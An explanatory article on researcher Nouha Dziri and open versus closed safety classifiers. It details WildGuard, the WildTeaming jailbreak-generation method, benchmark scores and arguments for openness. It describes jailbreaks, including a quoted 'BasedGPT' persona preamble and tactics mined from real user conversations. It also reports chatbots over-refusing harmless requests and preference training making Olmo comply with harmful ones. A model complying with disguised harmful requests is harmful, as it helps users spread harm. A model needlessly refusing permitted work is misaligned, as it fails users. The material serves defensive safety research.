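# Nouha Dziri on open safety tools and closed moderation of language models

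## Who is Nouha Dziri, and what makes a safety tool open or closed?

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and how to keep them from producing harmful text. In June 2024, while working at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, Dziri and colleagues released WildGuard, a safety classifier. Safety classifiers, also called moderation tools, filters or guard models, are models that label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as harmful or harmless. Ai2 published WildGuard with its training data and code. Many companies keep the training data and code for their own filters private, so outsiders can use the filters but cannot inspect them. Dziri has argued for publishing such tools, while critics worry that publishing them also helps people evade them.

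Dziri completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Alberta in 2022, according to *Nouha Dziri*, her entry in the online staff directory The Org. Her field was natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. She also worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, according to her profile on the social network Bluesky. Much of the research she lists in *Publications* concerns the limits of transformers, the network design behind most language models. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), she and fifteen co-authors concluded that the models of the day handled multi-step problems such as long multiplication by matching fragments of familiar solutions, without necessarily learning a systematic method.

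Dziri writes on her personal website that at Ai2 she co-led safety and post-training for Olmo, the institute's family of fully open language models. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and teach it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page from April 2025, *Nouha Dziri* (2025), gives her title as safety lead.

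Dziri appears to have left Ai2 since then. In *Towards Trustworthy LLMs*, his notes on her keynote in late April 2026 at ODSC, a data science conference, Bochman (2026) places her at Cohere Labs. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* describes Cohere Labs as the nonprofit research division of Cohere, an AI company in Toronto. One attendee's notes are weak evidence of where she works, but her personal website, which still lists Ai2 as her employer, has no news items after October 2024. Mila's *Nouha Dziri*, an undated directory page, lists her as an independent visiting researcher, which is compatible with a job elsewhere. Bochman adds that she now works on agents, which are models that plan and act with tools. WildGuard dates from her time at Ai2.

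### Two places to add safety

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, or they can use a separate classifier to screen its inputs and outputs. Many commercial services do both.

Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes "safety alignment" as the process by which chatbots learn, before release, to refuse malicious prompts. Developers typically pair requests with the replies they want, using refusals for harmful requests and useful answers for harmless ones. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it tends to reply that way. Because the model learns a tendency rather than a rule, it can fail on text unlike the training examples.

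Dziri (2024) gives an example of a harmful request in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, a post that introduced that year's release. The request is for a Twitter thread, in the voice of an expert, making the false claim that vaccines cause autism. A safety-trained model will normally decline this request if it is worded plainly. But the user might add a preamble, of a kind that Dziri also quotes, telling ChatGPT to answer once as itself and once as "BasedGPT", a character with no concern for law or ethics. This is a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model complies. The prompt is now less like the examples in training, and the model may write the thread.

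A classifier gives the operator two more chances to stop the anti-vaccine thread. It checks the prompt before the model receives it, and if it labels the prompt harmful, the system returns a standard refusal. If the jailbreak gets through, the classifier checks the finished response before the user sees it. Often only the request is disguised, so the thread may be easier to recognise than the prompt that produced it. Dziri and colleagues tested WildGuard this way, inserting a refusal whenever it flagged a prompt or a response.

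The same post has a harmless request: "How do I kill a Python process?" This means stopping a running program written in Python, a programming language. A well-trained model explains how, but one that has learned to associate "kill" with violence replies that it can't give instructions for violent acts. Declining a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. A classifier can make the same mistake by flagging the prompt before the model responds, which blocks an answer the model would have got right.

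A harm filter also cannot fix the model's over-refusal. A needless refusal contains nothing harmful, so a classifier that checks only for harm will pass it, just as it passes the correct answer. Dziri concludes from this case that a moderation tool needs a separate label for refusals, and WildGuard has one.

An operator can swap a filter without retraining the chatbot, but has to run it on every exchange. Trained refusal needs no second model, but changing it requires retraining the chatbot. Dziri treats neither as sufficient. In Bochman's account of the 2026 keynote, she said that developers have to build safety into a model's initial training, post-training and monitoring in use, and keep stress-testing it, instead of leaving safety to a last step before release.

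### How researchers score a safeguard

To grade a classifier, researchers need a set of examples that people have already labelled. Take 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. The classifier flags 120 prompts, of which 80 are harmful and 40 are harmless, and it misses the other 20 harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

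F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.667 × 0.80) / (0.667 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy would be misleading here because most prompts are harmless. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 900 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, but it would be useless, and its F1 score would be zero. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it is also low when either one is low. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall and 10% precision. Their simple average is 0.55, but the F1 score is only 0.18.

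F1 also misses some differences that matter to users. If precision and recall swapped values, the score would stay the same, but more harmful text would get through and fewer innocent requests would be refused. The score also depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. If half the prompts were harmful and the classifier above kept the same error rates, its F1 would rise from 0.73 to about 0.87. Readers therefore learn little from a published F1 score unless they also know what was in the test set.

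Researchers usually measure the safety of the chatbot itself by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts it complies with. They obtain this rate by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A model that complies with 30 of 200 jailbreak prompts has an attack success rate of 15%. A model that refused everything would get 0%, the best possible score, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal.

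Attack success rates are also less stable than they look. Traditional software exploits tend to work every time, but repeating an attack on a language model gives varying results, according to the slides of the *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), a session at a computational linguistics conference. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The rate also depends on which responses are counted as compliance. When there are thousands of responses, a classifier usually decides this, and its mistakes introduce errors into the attack success rate. Dziri gives this as one reason for wanting accurate classifiers, because public safety tests such as HarmBench and XSTest depend on judgments about whether a response is harmful or is a refusal.

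### Degrees of openness

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a classifier let the vaccine thread through. The developer's list of forbidden categories may leave out medical misinformation, the training data may have held too few examples of it, or the jailbreak's wording may have caused the error. The researcher's ability to test these explanations depends on what the developer has published.

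OpenAI's moderation API, as it stood in 2024, is an example of closed moderation. An API is an interface through which one program calls another. Here, the researcher sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets back a score for each category of harm. OpenAI publishes the categories, so the researcher can check whether they include medical misinformation. The researcher can also send reworded versions of the jailbreak to see how the scores change, and compute an F1 score on a private test set. But OpenAI doesn't release the training data or the weights, and it decides how long each version remains available, so the researcher may be unable to repeat a result a few months later. The ACL tutorial's slides warn that the extra layers in a hosted system wreck reproducibility, and note that some weaknesses in ChatGPT have been addressed within days through changes to the software around the model.

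With open weights, a researcher can download the trained model. Meta released Llama Guard 2 this way in April 2024. A researcher can keep one copy unchanged for years, run it on confidential text without sending that text to anyone, and examine its internal calculations. They can also train the copy further on vaccine misinformation and see whether it improves. But Meta did not publish the examples it used to train the classifier. Outsiders cannot count how many concerned vaccines, see how Meta labelled the borderline cases, or rule out that the examples included prompts from a public test. If they did, a high F1 score on that test would partly reflect memorization. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on jailbreaks, Dziri and co-authors observed that frontier developers had kept their safety training data closed.

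Ai2 released WildGuard with its weights, code and data. The dataset, WildGuardMix, has about 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories, including a test set of 5,299 human-labelled items. The researcher can search it for vaccines, read and dispute the labels, and look for overlap with public tests, then test a guess about the cause by adding or removing examples and training the classifier again. But the developers built WildGuard on Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released without its training data, so the researcher cannot trace what the model had learned before Ai2 began to train it.

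### What Dziri has said in public

Dziri has made few statements of her own on openness. The fullest is the signed post of 28 June 2024, which presents the release as a hub for open collaboration on safety. The papers on WildGuard and on WildTeaming, the red-teaming method that Ai2 released alongside it, give far more technical detail, but both have several authors, and Dziri is listed last of eight on the WildGuard paper. The papers are good evidence of what the group did but weaker evidence of any one member's opinions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), to which Dziri contributed, is weaker evidence still, because Mila's page lists more than 80 authors for it and no single sentence can safely be attributed to her.

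The rest are talks and interviews. Dziri's Bluesky posts and the list of interviews on Dziri's personal website (Dziri, 2025, *Press*) show when these took place and roughly what they were about.

| Date | Occasion | What is on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Invited talk, University of Cambridge | Title only, on the limits of transformers | Dziri, website |
| November 2024 | Meeting on AI safety held by Columbia University and Mozilla | Dziri led the sessions on agents, and discussed with France's AI minister the urgency of regulatory frameworks for them | Dziri, Bluesky |
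| December 2024 | Panel at the launch of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons | Dziri praised the "great open community work" behind it | Dziri, Bluesky |
| March 2025 | Women in AI Research podcast | Topics only: a research career and the limits of language models | Dziri, press list; Dziri, Bluesky |
| May 2025 | Symposium on trustworthy models at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi | That Dziri spoke | Dziri, Bluesky |
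| April 2026 | ODSC keynote | An attendee's notes, not a transcript | Bochman |

Only the MLCommons remark touches on openness, and it is a compliment to a project, not an argument.

Dziri also published a blog post in September 2024, which the personal website lists as "Current Paradigms of LLMs Safety Alignment are superficial". Two other works bear on the same idea, though neither is a substitute for the post. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024), which Dziri co-wrote, compared models before and after alignment training and found that they made nearly identical choices at most points in a text, differing mostly in stylistic words. That result concerns alignment training in general, not refusals specifically. The 2026 keynote dealt more directly with safety. By Bochman's account, Dziri said that models refuse an obviously harmful prompt but comply when someone phrases the same request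 in an unusual way, which suggests that their safety behaviour is often shallow pattern recognition. Other researchers coined the similar phrase "shallow safety alignment", which Princeton University reported in connection with a prize-winning 2025 paper.

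## What did Dziri's group release, and how well does it work?

Ai2 released WildGuard and WildGuardMix as part of the Ai2 Safety Toolkit. The toolkit also contained WildTeaming, a program that generates jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples made with that program. Both are for training chatbots to refuse. Dziri's post also lists a suite of safety tests and two chatbots trained on WildJailbreak, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

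### How the group built WildGuard

WildGuard takes a user's prompt and, if there is one, the chatbot's response. It predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes 86,759 training items from four sources. Of these items, 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response.

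| Source of the prompts | Items | Share | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 40,356 | 47% | The group's intended labels, with GPT-4 as a check |
| Synthetic direct requests and harmless lookalikes | 35,024 | 40% | The same |
| Prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 1,888 | 2% | OpenAI's moderation API |

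The researchers began the direct requests by listing narrow topics by hand under 13 risk categories, such as cyberattacks and the disclosure of private information. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote harmful requests on each topic. It also wrote harmless requests that look alarming, such as asking for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick* or how to strike a match safely. These harmless requests are meant to prevent errors such as flagging the question about killing a Python process.

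WildTeaming then disguised requests of both kinds. To build it, the group searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for prompts in which users had got around a model's safeguards. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports about 16,850 such prompts. Researchers examined about 200 of them by hand to start a catalogue of tactics, which GPT-4 extended to about 5,700 distinct ones. A language model applies a few of these tactics to a plain request, and two small classifiers discard results that have drifted off topic or are no longer risky. Disguising the harmless requests too gives WildGuard examples that read like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

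For 17,821 of the synthetic prompts, the group collected one refusal and one compliant answer by instructing a set of language models either to refuse or to comply. Training on both outcomes for the same prompt kept WildGuard from predicting the response's labels from the prompt alone. The group also used GPT-4 to generate responses of the kinds that an early version of the classifier had misclassified, mostly answers that open with a warning and then help.

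Training took about five hours on four graphics processors, and the group paid its human annotators $4,305 in total. The choice of starting model made little difference on the group's own test of harmful prompts, where versions built on six different models all had F1 scores between 88.2 and 89.5 out of 100. The version built on Ai2's OLMo scored 88.4, compared with 88.9 for the Mistral version that Ai2 released. On public tests of harmful responses, the OLMo version trailed by more, 79.7 to 82.4.

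### Why refusal has its own label

A classifier that checks only for harm lets needless refusals through and also makes refusals hard to count. Researchers who use one have to treat every harmless response as a refusal and every harmful one as compliance. That works tolerably when all the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard 2 scored 85.0 this way on the harmful prompts in a test built on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal.

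Its score fell to 64.1 on all the prompts together, because a helpful answer to an innocent question counted as a refusal. A simple search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" scored 71.0, WildGuard 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1.

Han and colleagues also report that training one model on three tasks worked better than training three separate models, except on the refusals in the XSTest-based test. The gain was large for harmful responses on public tests, where the score rose from 76.4 to 82.4. The evidence is weaker for harmful prompts. In the main text, the single-task model averages 86.0 on public tests, just under WildGuard's 86.1, but its individual scores in the appendix average 87.0, which would put it ahead. The clearer benefit is that an operator can run one model instead of three.

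### Scores against GPT-4 and open rivals

The group's own test set, WildGuardTest, contains a little over 1,700 exchanges and 5,299 labels, up to three for each exchange. Three people judged every exchange, and the majority view became the label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. A kappa of 0 means annotators agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The annotators usually agreed about refusals but often disagreed about harm, so a classifier that contradicts a harm label sometimes has a defensible answer.

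| F1 on WildGuardTest | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, all | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 (Aegis-Guard-Defensive) |
| Harmful prompts, jailbreak style | 85.5 | 81.6 | 74.5 (Aegis-Guard-Defensive) |
| Harmful prompts, direct | 91.7 | 93.4 | 85.6 (Llama Guard 2) |
| Harmful responses | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 (MD-Judge) |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 (HarmBench-Llama) |

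WildGuard beat GPT-4 at recognising disguised requests, but GPT-4 did better on direct requests, harmful responses and refusals. MD-Judge, an open classifier for responses, also did slightly better than WildGuard on harmful responses. Han and colleagues did not repeat their training runs to see how much the scores vary by chance, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

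The published percentages are easy to misread because some are differences in points and others are relative gains. On jailbreak-style prompts, the group's model scored 85.5 and GPT-4 scored 81.6, a lead of 3.9 points, or 4.8% of GPT-4's score. The final paper gives this lead as 3.9%, while Ai2's model card still gives 4.8%. The paper's largest figure, a 26.4% improvement in detecting refusals, is a relative gain. It equals 18.5 points over the one existing open model trained for that task. The gain over the strongest open rival was 15.5 points.

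On public tests, WildGuard averaged 86.1 at detecting harmful prompts, compared with 84.6 for GPT-4. For harmful responses, WildGuard averaged 82.4 and GPT-4 averaged 82.0. This second lead is doubtful because Han and colleagues report two different GPT-4 scores on one of the four tests, 83.0 in the appendix and 86.1 in the main text. If the higher score is right, GPT-4 had the better average for harmful responses.

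OpenAI's moderation API scored only 12.1 on the prompts in WildGuardTest. On a test set that OpenAI published, the API scored 79.0 and WildGuard scored 72.1. The two developers defined harm differently, and each tool did better on its own developer's test.

### WildGuard as a filter

To see what WildGuard would do in use, the group had it screen the prompts and responses of Tulu 2, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They sent the chatbot 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged whether each final response complied. In counts, the results were:

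| Filter | Harmful prompts that succeeded, of 2,000 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,596 (79.8%) | 0 (0%) |
| WildGuard | 48 (2.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 248 (12.4%) | 40 (16.0%) |
| MD-Judge | 514 (25.7%) | 11 (4.4%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1,062 (53.1%) | 2 (0.8%) |

WildGuard stopped 1,548 attacks and caused one needless refusal. The test included only 250 harmless prompts, though, so this result is statistically consistent with a true needless-refusal rate of up to about 2%. The group repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3, which already refused most of the attacks. With WildGuard, successful attacks fell from 348 to 22, and needless refusals rose from 19 to 20.

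These results probably overstate how well WildGuard would handle unfamiliar attacks. WildTeaming generated the jailbreaks in both the test and WildGuard's training data, while the rival filters had not been trained on jailbreaks from WildTeaming. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes the test sets as "held-out in-domain", meaning that the prompts were new to WildGuard but of a familiar kind.

The jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest came from the same generator as the synthetic jailbreaks in WildGuard's training data. When the group removed those jailbreaks from the training data, WildGuard's score on the test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, still above the best open rival but 4.5 points below GPT-4. WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on disguised requests therefore depended on training with attacks from that generator.

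Real conversations make up only 2% of the training data, but removing them cut the score on ToxicChat, a public test drawn from real users' prompts, from 70.8 to 60.5. Han and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not match what people write, and that their sample of real prompts is small.

### Training a chatbot on WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak applies the same method to the chatbot itself. It contains about 50,000 direct harmful requests, 50,000 harmless requests that resemble them, 83,000 harmful jailbreaks and 79,000 harmless prompts in jailbreak style. The harmful prompts come with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers, most of them written by GPT-3.5.

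The group trained a model on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They compared it with a model trained on the general examples alone. Adding WildJailbreak reduced attack success on HarmBench's direct requests from 59.1% to 3.1%, and on jailbreaks from WildTeaming from 71.0% to 1.7%. Attack success fell less on a separate collection of jailbreaks, from 66.0% to 14.0%. This difference would be expected if part of the protection is specific to jailbreaks generated by WildTeaming. General ability hardly changed, with the model doing slightly better on one test of conversation and slightly worse on another.

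The harmless examples were needed to prevent excessive refusals. A version trained only on the harmful half of WildJailbreak refused 136 of 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts (54.4%), while the version trained on all the data refused 4 (1.6%).

Training and filtering gave almost identical protection on the group's 2,000 test attacks. A Tulu 2 model trained on WildJailbreak let 46 attacks through without a filter, while the same model without that training let 48 through with WildGuard as a filter. Adding WildGuard to the trained model reduced the number to 14.

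### An open tool made partly with closed ones

Han and colleagues present WildGuard as an alternative to costly services whose behaviour can change, but they used such services at nearly every stage of building it. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests and many of the difficult responses, and it labelled or checked most of the data. The tactics in WildTeaming came from conversations selected with OpenAI's moderation API, which also labelled the real prompts in WildGuard's training set.

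Outsiders can read and dispute every label, but they cannot find out why GPT-4 assigned it. Any consistent bias in how GPT-4 labels harm may also have passed into WildGuard. To check for errors, the group had people relabel 500 items. GPT-4's labels matched 92% of the human labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses, where the human annotators also agreed least with one another.

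The researchers also used GPT-4 to check the test set. After the annotators voted, the researchers reviewed the labels that GPT-4 disagreed with. Any corrections would have moved the labels towards GPT-4's answers. This could have raised the scores of both GPT-4 and WildGuard, which had learned from GPT-4.

A model taught by GPT-4 could outperform it on disguised requests, probably because the group knew which requests were harmful before WildTeaming disguised them. The intended labels for those prompts therefore did not depend on GPT-4 detecting the harm in the disguised versions.

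### Tests since 2024

Developers have since released stronger classifiers, so the 2024 rankings are out of date. Researchers still test WildGuard against the newer models, and it has performed better than expected for its age.

*RealGuard* (2026) appears to rerun the tests for harmful responses. WildGuard's five scores were within 0.4 points of those from 2024, which is good evidence that the original numbers were sound. WildGuard averaged 77.9, weighted by the size of each test. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 81.3 in its strict mode, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 64.4. On the XSTest responses, WildGuard still beat every version of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard in the comparison.

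For harmful prompts in English, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives WildGuard an average of 85.8 and the largest Qwen3Guard 90.0. Most of that gap comes from the scoring. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which operators can treat as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode), and the Qwen Team counted the better mode's score on each test. An operator has to choose one mode without knowing the right answers. With a single mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 or 86.3, barely above WildGuard. The report's WildGuard scores on the older tests match those in the 2024 paper to the decimal, so the Qwen Team may have copied them instead of running the model again.

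A broader comparison comes from three researchers at the AI company Domyn. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 classifiers on 79,331 English texts and ranked them by recall, the share of harmful texts caught:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1 |
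| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0 |

WildGuard came third of the 14 by recall and by F1. But the test measures detection of offensive language more than of dangerous requests. About 85% of the texts, including all the harmless ones, come from a collection of web text that an automatic toxicity score had labelled. WildGuard caught 67% of the texts labelled toxic in that collection, but all 257 of the harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar test, StrongREJECT. Qwen3Guard's first place depends on counting "controversial" as harmful. Otherwise its recall falls to 46.8% and it drops to tenth.

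*Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that a new method, T3, beat WildGuard on the WildGuardMix data. But the comparison counts every jailbreak-style prompt as harmful, including the harmless ones that WildGuard was trained to allow. It is therefore weak evidence of which tool recognises harm better.

### Limits and present use

WildGuard handles only English text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Dziri co-wrote, lists this limit in a survey of filters and identifies the shortage of multilingual and multimodal safety tests as a general gap. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, and one version can check a response while the chatbot is still writing it, whereas WildGuard checks responses only after they are finished. WildGuard also does not indicate which of the 13 kinds of harm it has found, so an operator cannot use its output to block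 some categories and allow others.

Many chatbots now write out long reasoning before they answer, and WildGuard's training data contains nothing designed to represent it. On a Qwen Team test that includes such reasoning, WildGuard scored 71.4, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 84.0.

Researchers still use WildGuard as a standard comparison. *PGuard* (November 2026) compares a new classifier with WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. *TRACE* (2026) includes WildGuard in a table of classifiers and their training data. The table names a dataset for each of WildGuard, PolyGuard and NVIDIA's model, but lists "In-house Data" for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

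Researchers also use WildGuard to grade other work. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, WildGuard decides the cases that earlier grading steps leave undecided. The researchers chose it after comparing several judges, though partly on exchanges from WildGuardTest, where WildGuard has an advantage. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also uses WildGuardTest as one of three datasets in a benchmark of safety classifiers that it made with NVIDIA.

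There is less evidence that products use WildGuard. Mozilla.ai supports the model in any-guardrail, its software library for running safety filters, according to the library's *WildGuard* page. In late 2024, Ai2's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 26,700 downloads. Mixpeek, a company that sells access to the model, lists about 106,000 downloads a month on its undated page *wildguard*. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, and neither figure shows how many services rely on WildGuard. Ai2 seems to have done little further work on the code, because an Ecosyste.ms index last updated in September 2025 dates the latest change to December 2024.

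## Why do Dziri and Ai2 argue that safety work should be open?

In her June 2024 post, Dziri wrote that economic and military pressures on AI development will likely outpace efforts to make language models safe. She offered the toolkit as a shared resource that academic researchers and companies could use to work on the problem together.

The claim about pressure is a forecast, and Dziri gives no evidence for it in the post. The benefit of sharing is easier to check. A small developer who wants a chatbot to resist jailbreaks can download WildJailbreak instead of paying to generate similar data. This saves money even if the forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show that closed tools are worse. That argument appears in the papers Dziri co-wrote and in Ai2's unsigned statements.

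### Complaints about closed filters

In the WildGuard paper, Han and colleagues object that hosted moderation services cost money and that changes to them make research hard to repeat. François and colleagues see a similar problem for developers, whose products may behave differently after an update.

Open weights are enough to avoid this, so Llama Guard 2 answers the complaint as well as WildGuard does.

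François and colleagues also complain that classifiers are harder to compare when providers return only a label. Many classifiers calculate a probability that a text is harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking it. If a classifier gives the request for an anti-vaccine thread a probability of 0.7 and the question about killing a Python process 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 correctly blocks only the first, while 0.3 blocks both and 0.8 blocks neither. To compare classifiers without depending on one threshold, researchers use average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and can't be calculated from labels alone.

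François and colleagues name GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure service as examples. The complaint does not apply to every closed filter, because OpenAI's moderation API returns scores.

### Closed training data

Han and colleagues also criticise developers, including those of many open-weight models, for not disclosing what they trained their classifiers on. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Dziri and co-authors made the same complaint about the data that frontier developers use to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

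They also found the public alternatives too simple. In samples from three public safety datasets, they counted about two disguising tactics per prompt, compared with about six in jailbreaks written by real users. GPT-4 did most of the counting, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is large. A chatbot trained only on the public data would have seen few elaborate disguises. Anthropic released one of the three datasets, HH-RLHF, but keeps its models' weights closed, so a company can publish some safety data without opening a model.

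Developers of leading open-weight models still rarely publish their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This finding is about training data in general, not safety data specifically. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) lists exceptions including Ai2's models, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and a project called Marin. He places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between because NVIDIA releases much of their data, but not all.

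### "Band-aids" and undocumented feedback

Six weeks after Dziri's post, Ai2 argued for openness in work on chatbots as well as filters. Ai2's unsigned *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) starts from the premise that safe behaviour is hard to define, because the same word can be harmless in one request and dangerous in another. Ai2 argues that to build good safeguards, researchers have to find out what a model has learned and from which data, and that they cannot do this from its output alone.

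Ai2 then criticises how companies fix closed models. Outside researchers find jailbreaks and share them freely with the company, which may act on the reports but does not document how. According to Ai2, the resulting fixes tend to be "band-aids" that block one narrow behaviour at a time and often don't last.

Ai2 gives no example of a fix that failed. It also overstates the problem when it says researchers limited to an API have "no hope" of doing the research needed for safe design and regulation. Researchers can find many failures through an API, although finding the causes is much harder. Dziri's group used WildTeaming to find jailbreaks for GPT-4 without access to its weights.

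Openness also does not prevent narrow fixes, since training on WildJailbreak worked less well against jailbreaks from a separate collection. But because the data are public, outsiders can check which tactics the training covered and add others.

### The Columbia Convening

The longest discussion of openness with Dziri's name on it came out of a meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, where Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. A working group of twelve had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. At the meeting, participants matched harms with tools that might prevent them and looked for harms that no existing tool addressed well.

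Dziri and nineteen co-authors wrote the proceedings, which came out in June 2025. The proceedings contain a research agenda, which contributed to France's AI summit of February 2025, and surveys of safety tools and content filters for open models.

The authors included staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI as well as academics and campaigners, but the hosts had publicly supported openness in 2023, when they coordinated an open letter that called it "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. The proceedings are good evidence of what supporters of openness agree on, but weaker evidence of what the wider field thinks.

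François and colleagues argue that openness lets outsiders examine a company's models and tools. They cite Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released to help researchers study the internal calculations of its open-weight Gemma models. They also argue that more people should decide what counts as harm. A school and a hospital accept different risks, and communities differ in language and culture, so a single definition will suit some of them badly, but people can adapt an open tool to their own setting.

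WildGuard supports this argument only in part. It is limited to English and does not separate kinds of harm. A hospital that wanted different rules would have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier. This is possible because Ai2 published the data, but few hospitals have the staff for it.

In the proceedings, François and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Closed models usually come with some filters when developers reach them through an API, but developers who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often overlap or don't work together. The researchers also found few good defences for agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. They wanted more involvement from the communities that AI harms most.

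The group focused on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little technical skill. It set aside highly capable attackers, so its case for openness does not cover some of the people critics worry about most.

### Which arguments require openness?

A company could answer many of these complaints while keeping its model closed:

| Complaint | What a closed provider could do | What would remain |
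|---|---|---|
| The filter is costly | Offer it free | Operators would still have to send users' text to the provider |
| It changes without warning | Keep dated versions available for years | The provider could still withdraw them |
| It returns no probabilities | Return a score with each label | Little, as far as measurement is concerned |
| Its training data are secret | Publish the data, or let researchers search them under an agreement | Outsiders could not repeat the provider's own training |
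| Outside reports disappear | Publish each report and fix, with test results from before and after | Outsiders could confirm a fix only if the old version stayed available |
| One developer defines harm | Let customers write their own rules | The provider would decide how much they could change |

Giving researchers access to secret data would help, but the provider would choose the researchers. Published test results would help customers compare filters, as long as someone independent ran the tests.

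Most of these complaints support open classifiers, not fully open chatbots. A company could publish a filter with all its data and still sell access to a closed chatbot. Ai2's stronger argument for opening the chatbot itself is that researchers need to trace its behaviour to a cause. Versions that stay fixed and test results help them describe the behaviour, but to find the cause they need to be able to see and change the training data.

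### Tracing a fault in Olmo

A study by Goodfire, a company that investigates how AI models work internally, illustrates the difference. Goodfire examined preference training, a part of post-training in which developers show a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and train it towards the one marked as better. Goodfire studied Olmo 3 using Dolci, the published collection of pairs on which Ai2 had trained it (Ai2, 2026).

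Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs of responses in which the preferred one encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then made targeted changes and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains.

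Goodfire's method, which it calls predictive data debugging, predicts which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen or weaken before a full training run. The method also revealed changes that few people would think to test for. For example, Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

For this study, Goodfire needed the individual pairs, copies of the model from different stages of training, the training recipe and a consistent set of tests. With open weights alone, the researchers could not have looked up the pairs that weakened the refusals. A closed company's staff, or outsiders admitted under an agreement, could do the same study on the company's model, but other researchers would need the company's permission to check the result.

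Ai2 has an interest in promoting this example, and its account gives no figures for how much harmful compliance rose or how much the changes reduced it. The study also shows a limit of openness. Publishing the pairs did not keep the flaw out of Olmo, though it later let people outside Ai2 find part of the cause.

Other researchers have used the same access for questions unrelated to safety. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes work linking social reasoning to training text rich in dialogue and personal relationships.

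### Safety in Ai2's strategy

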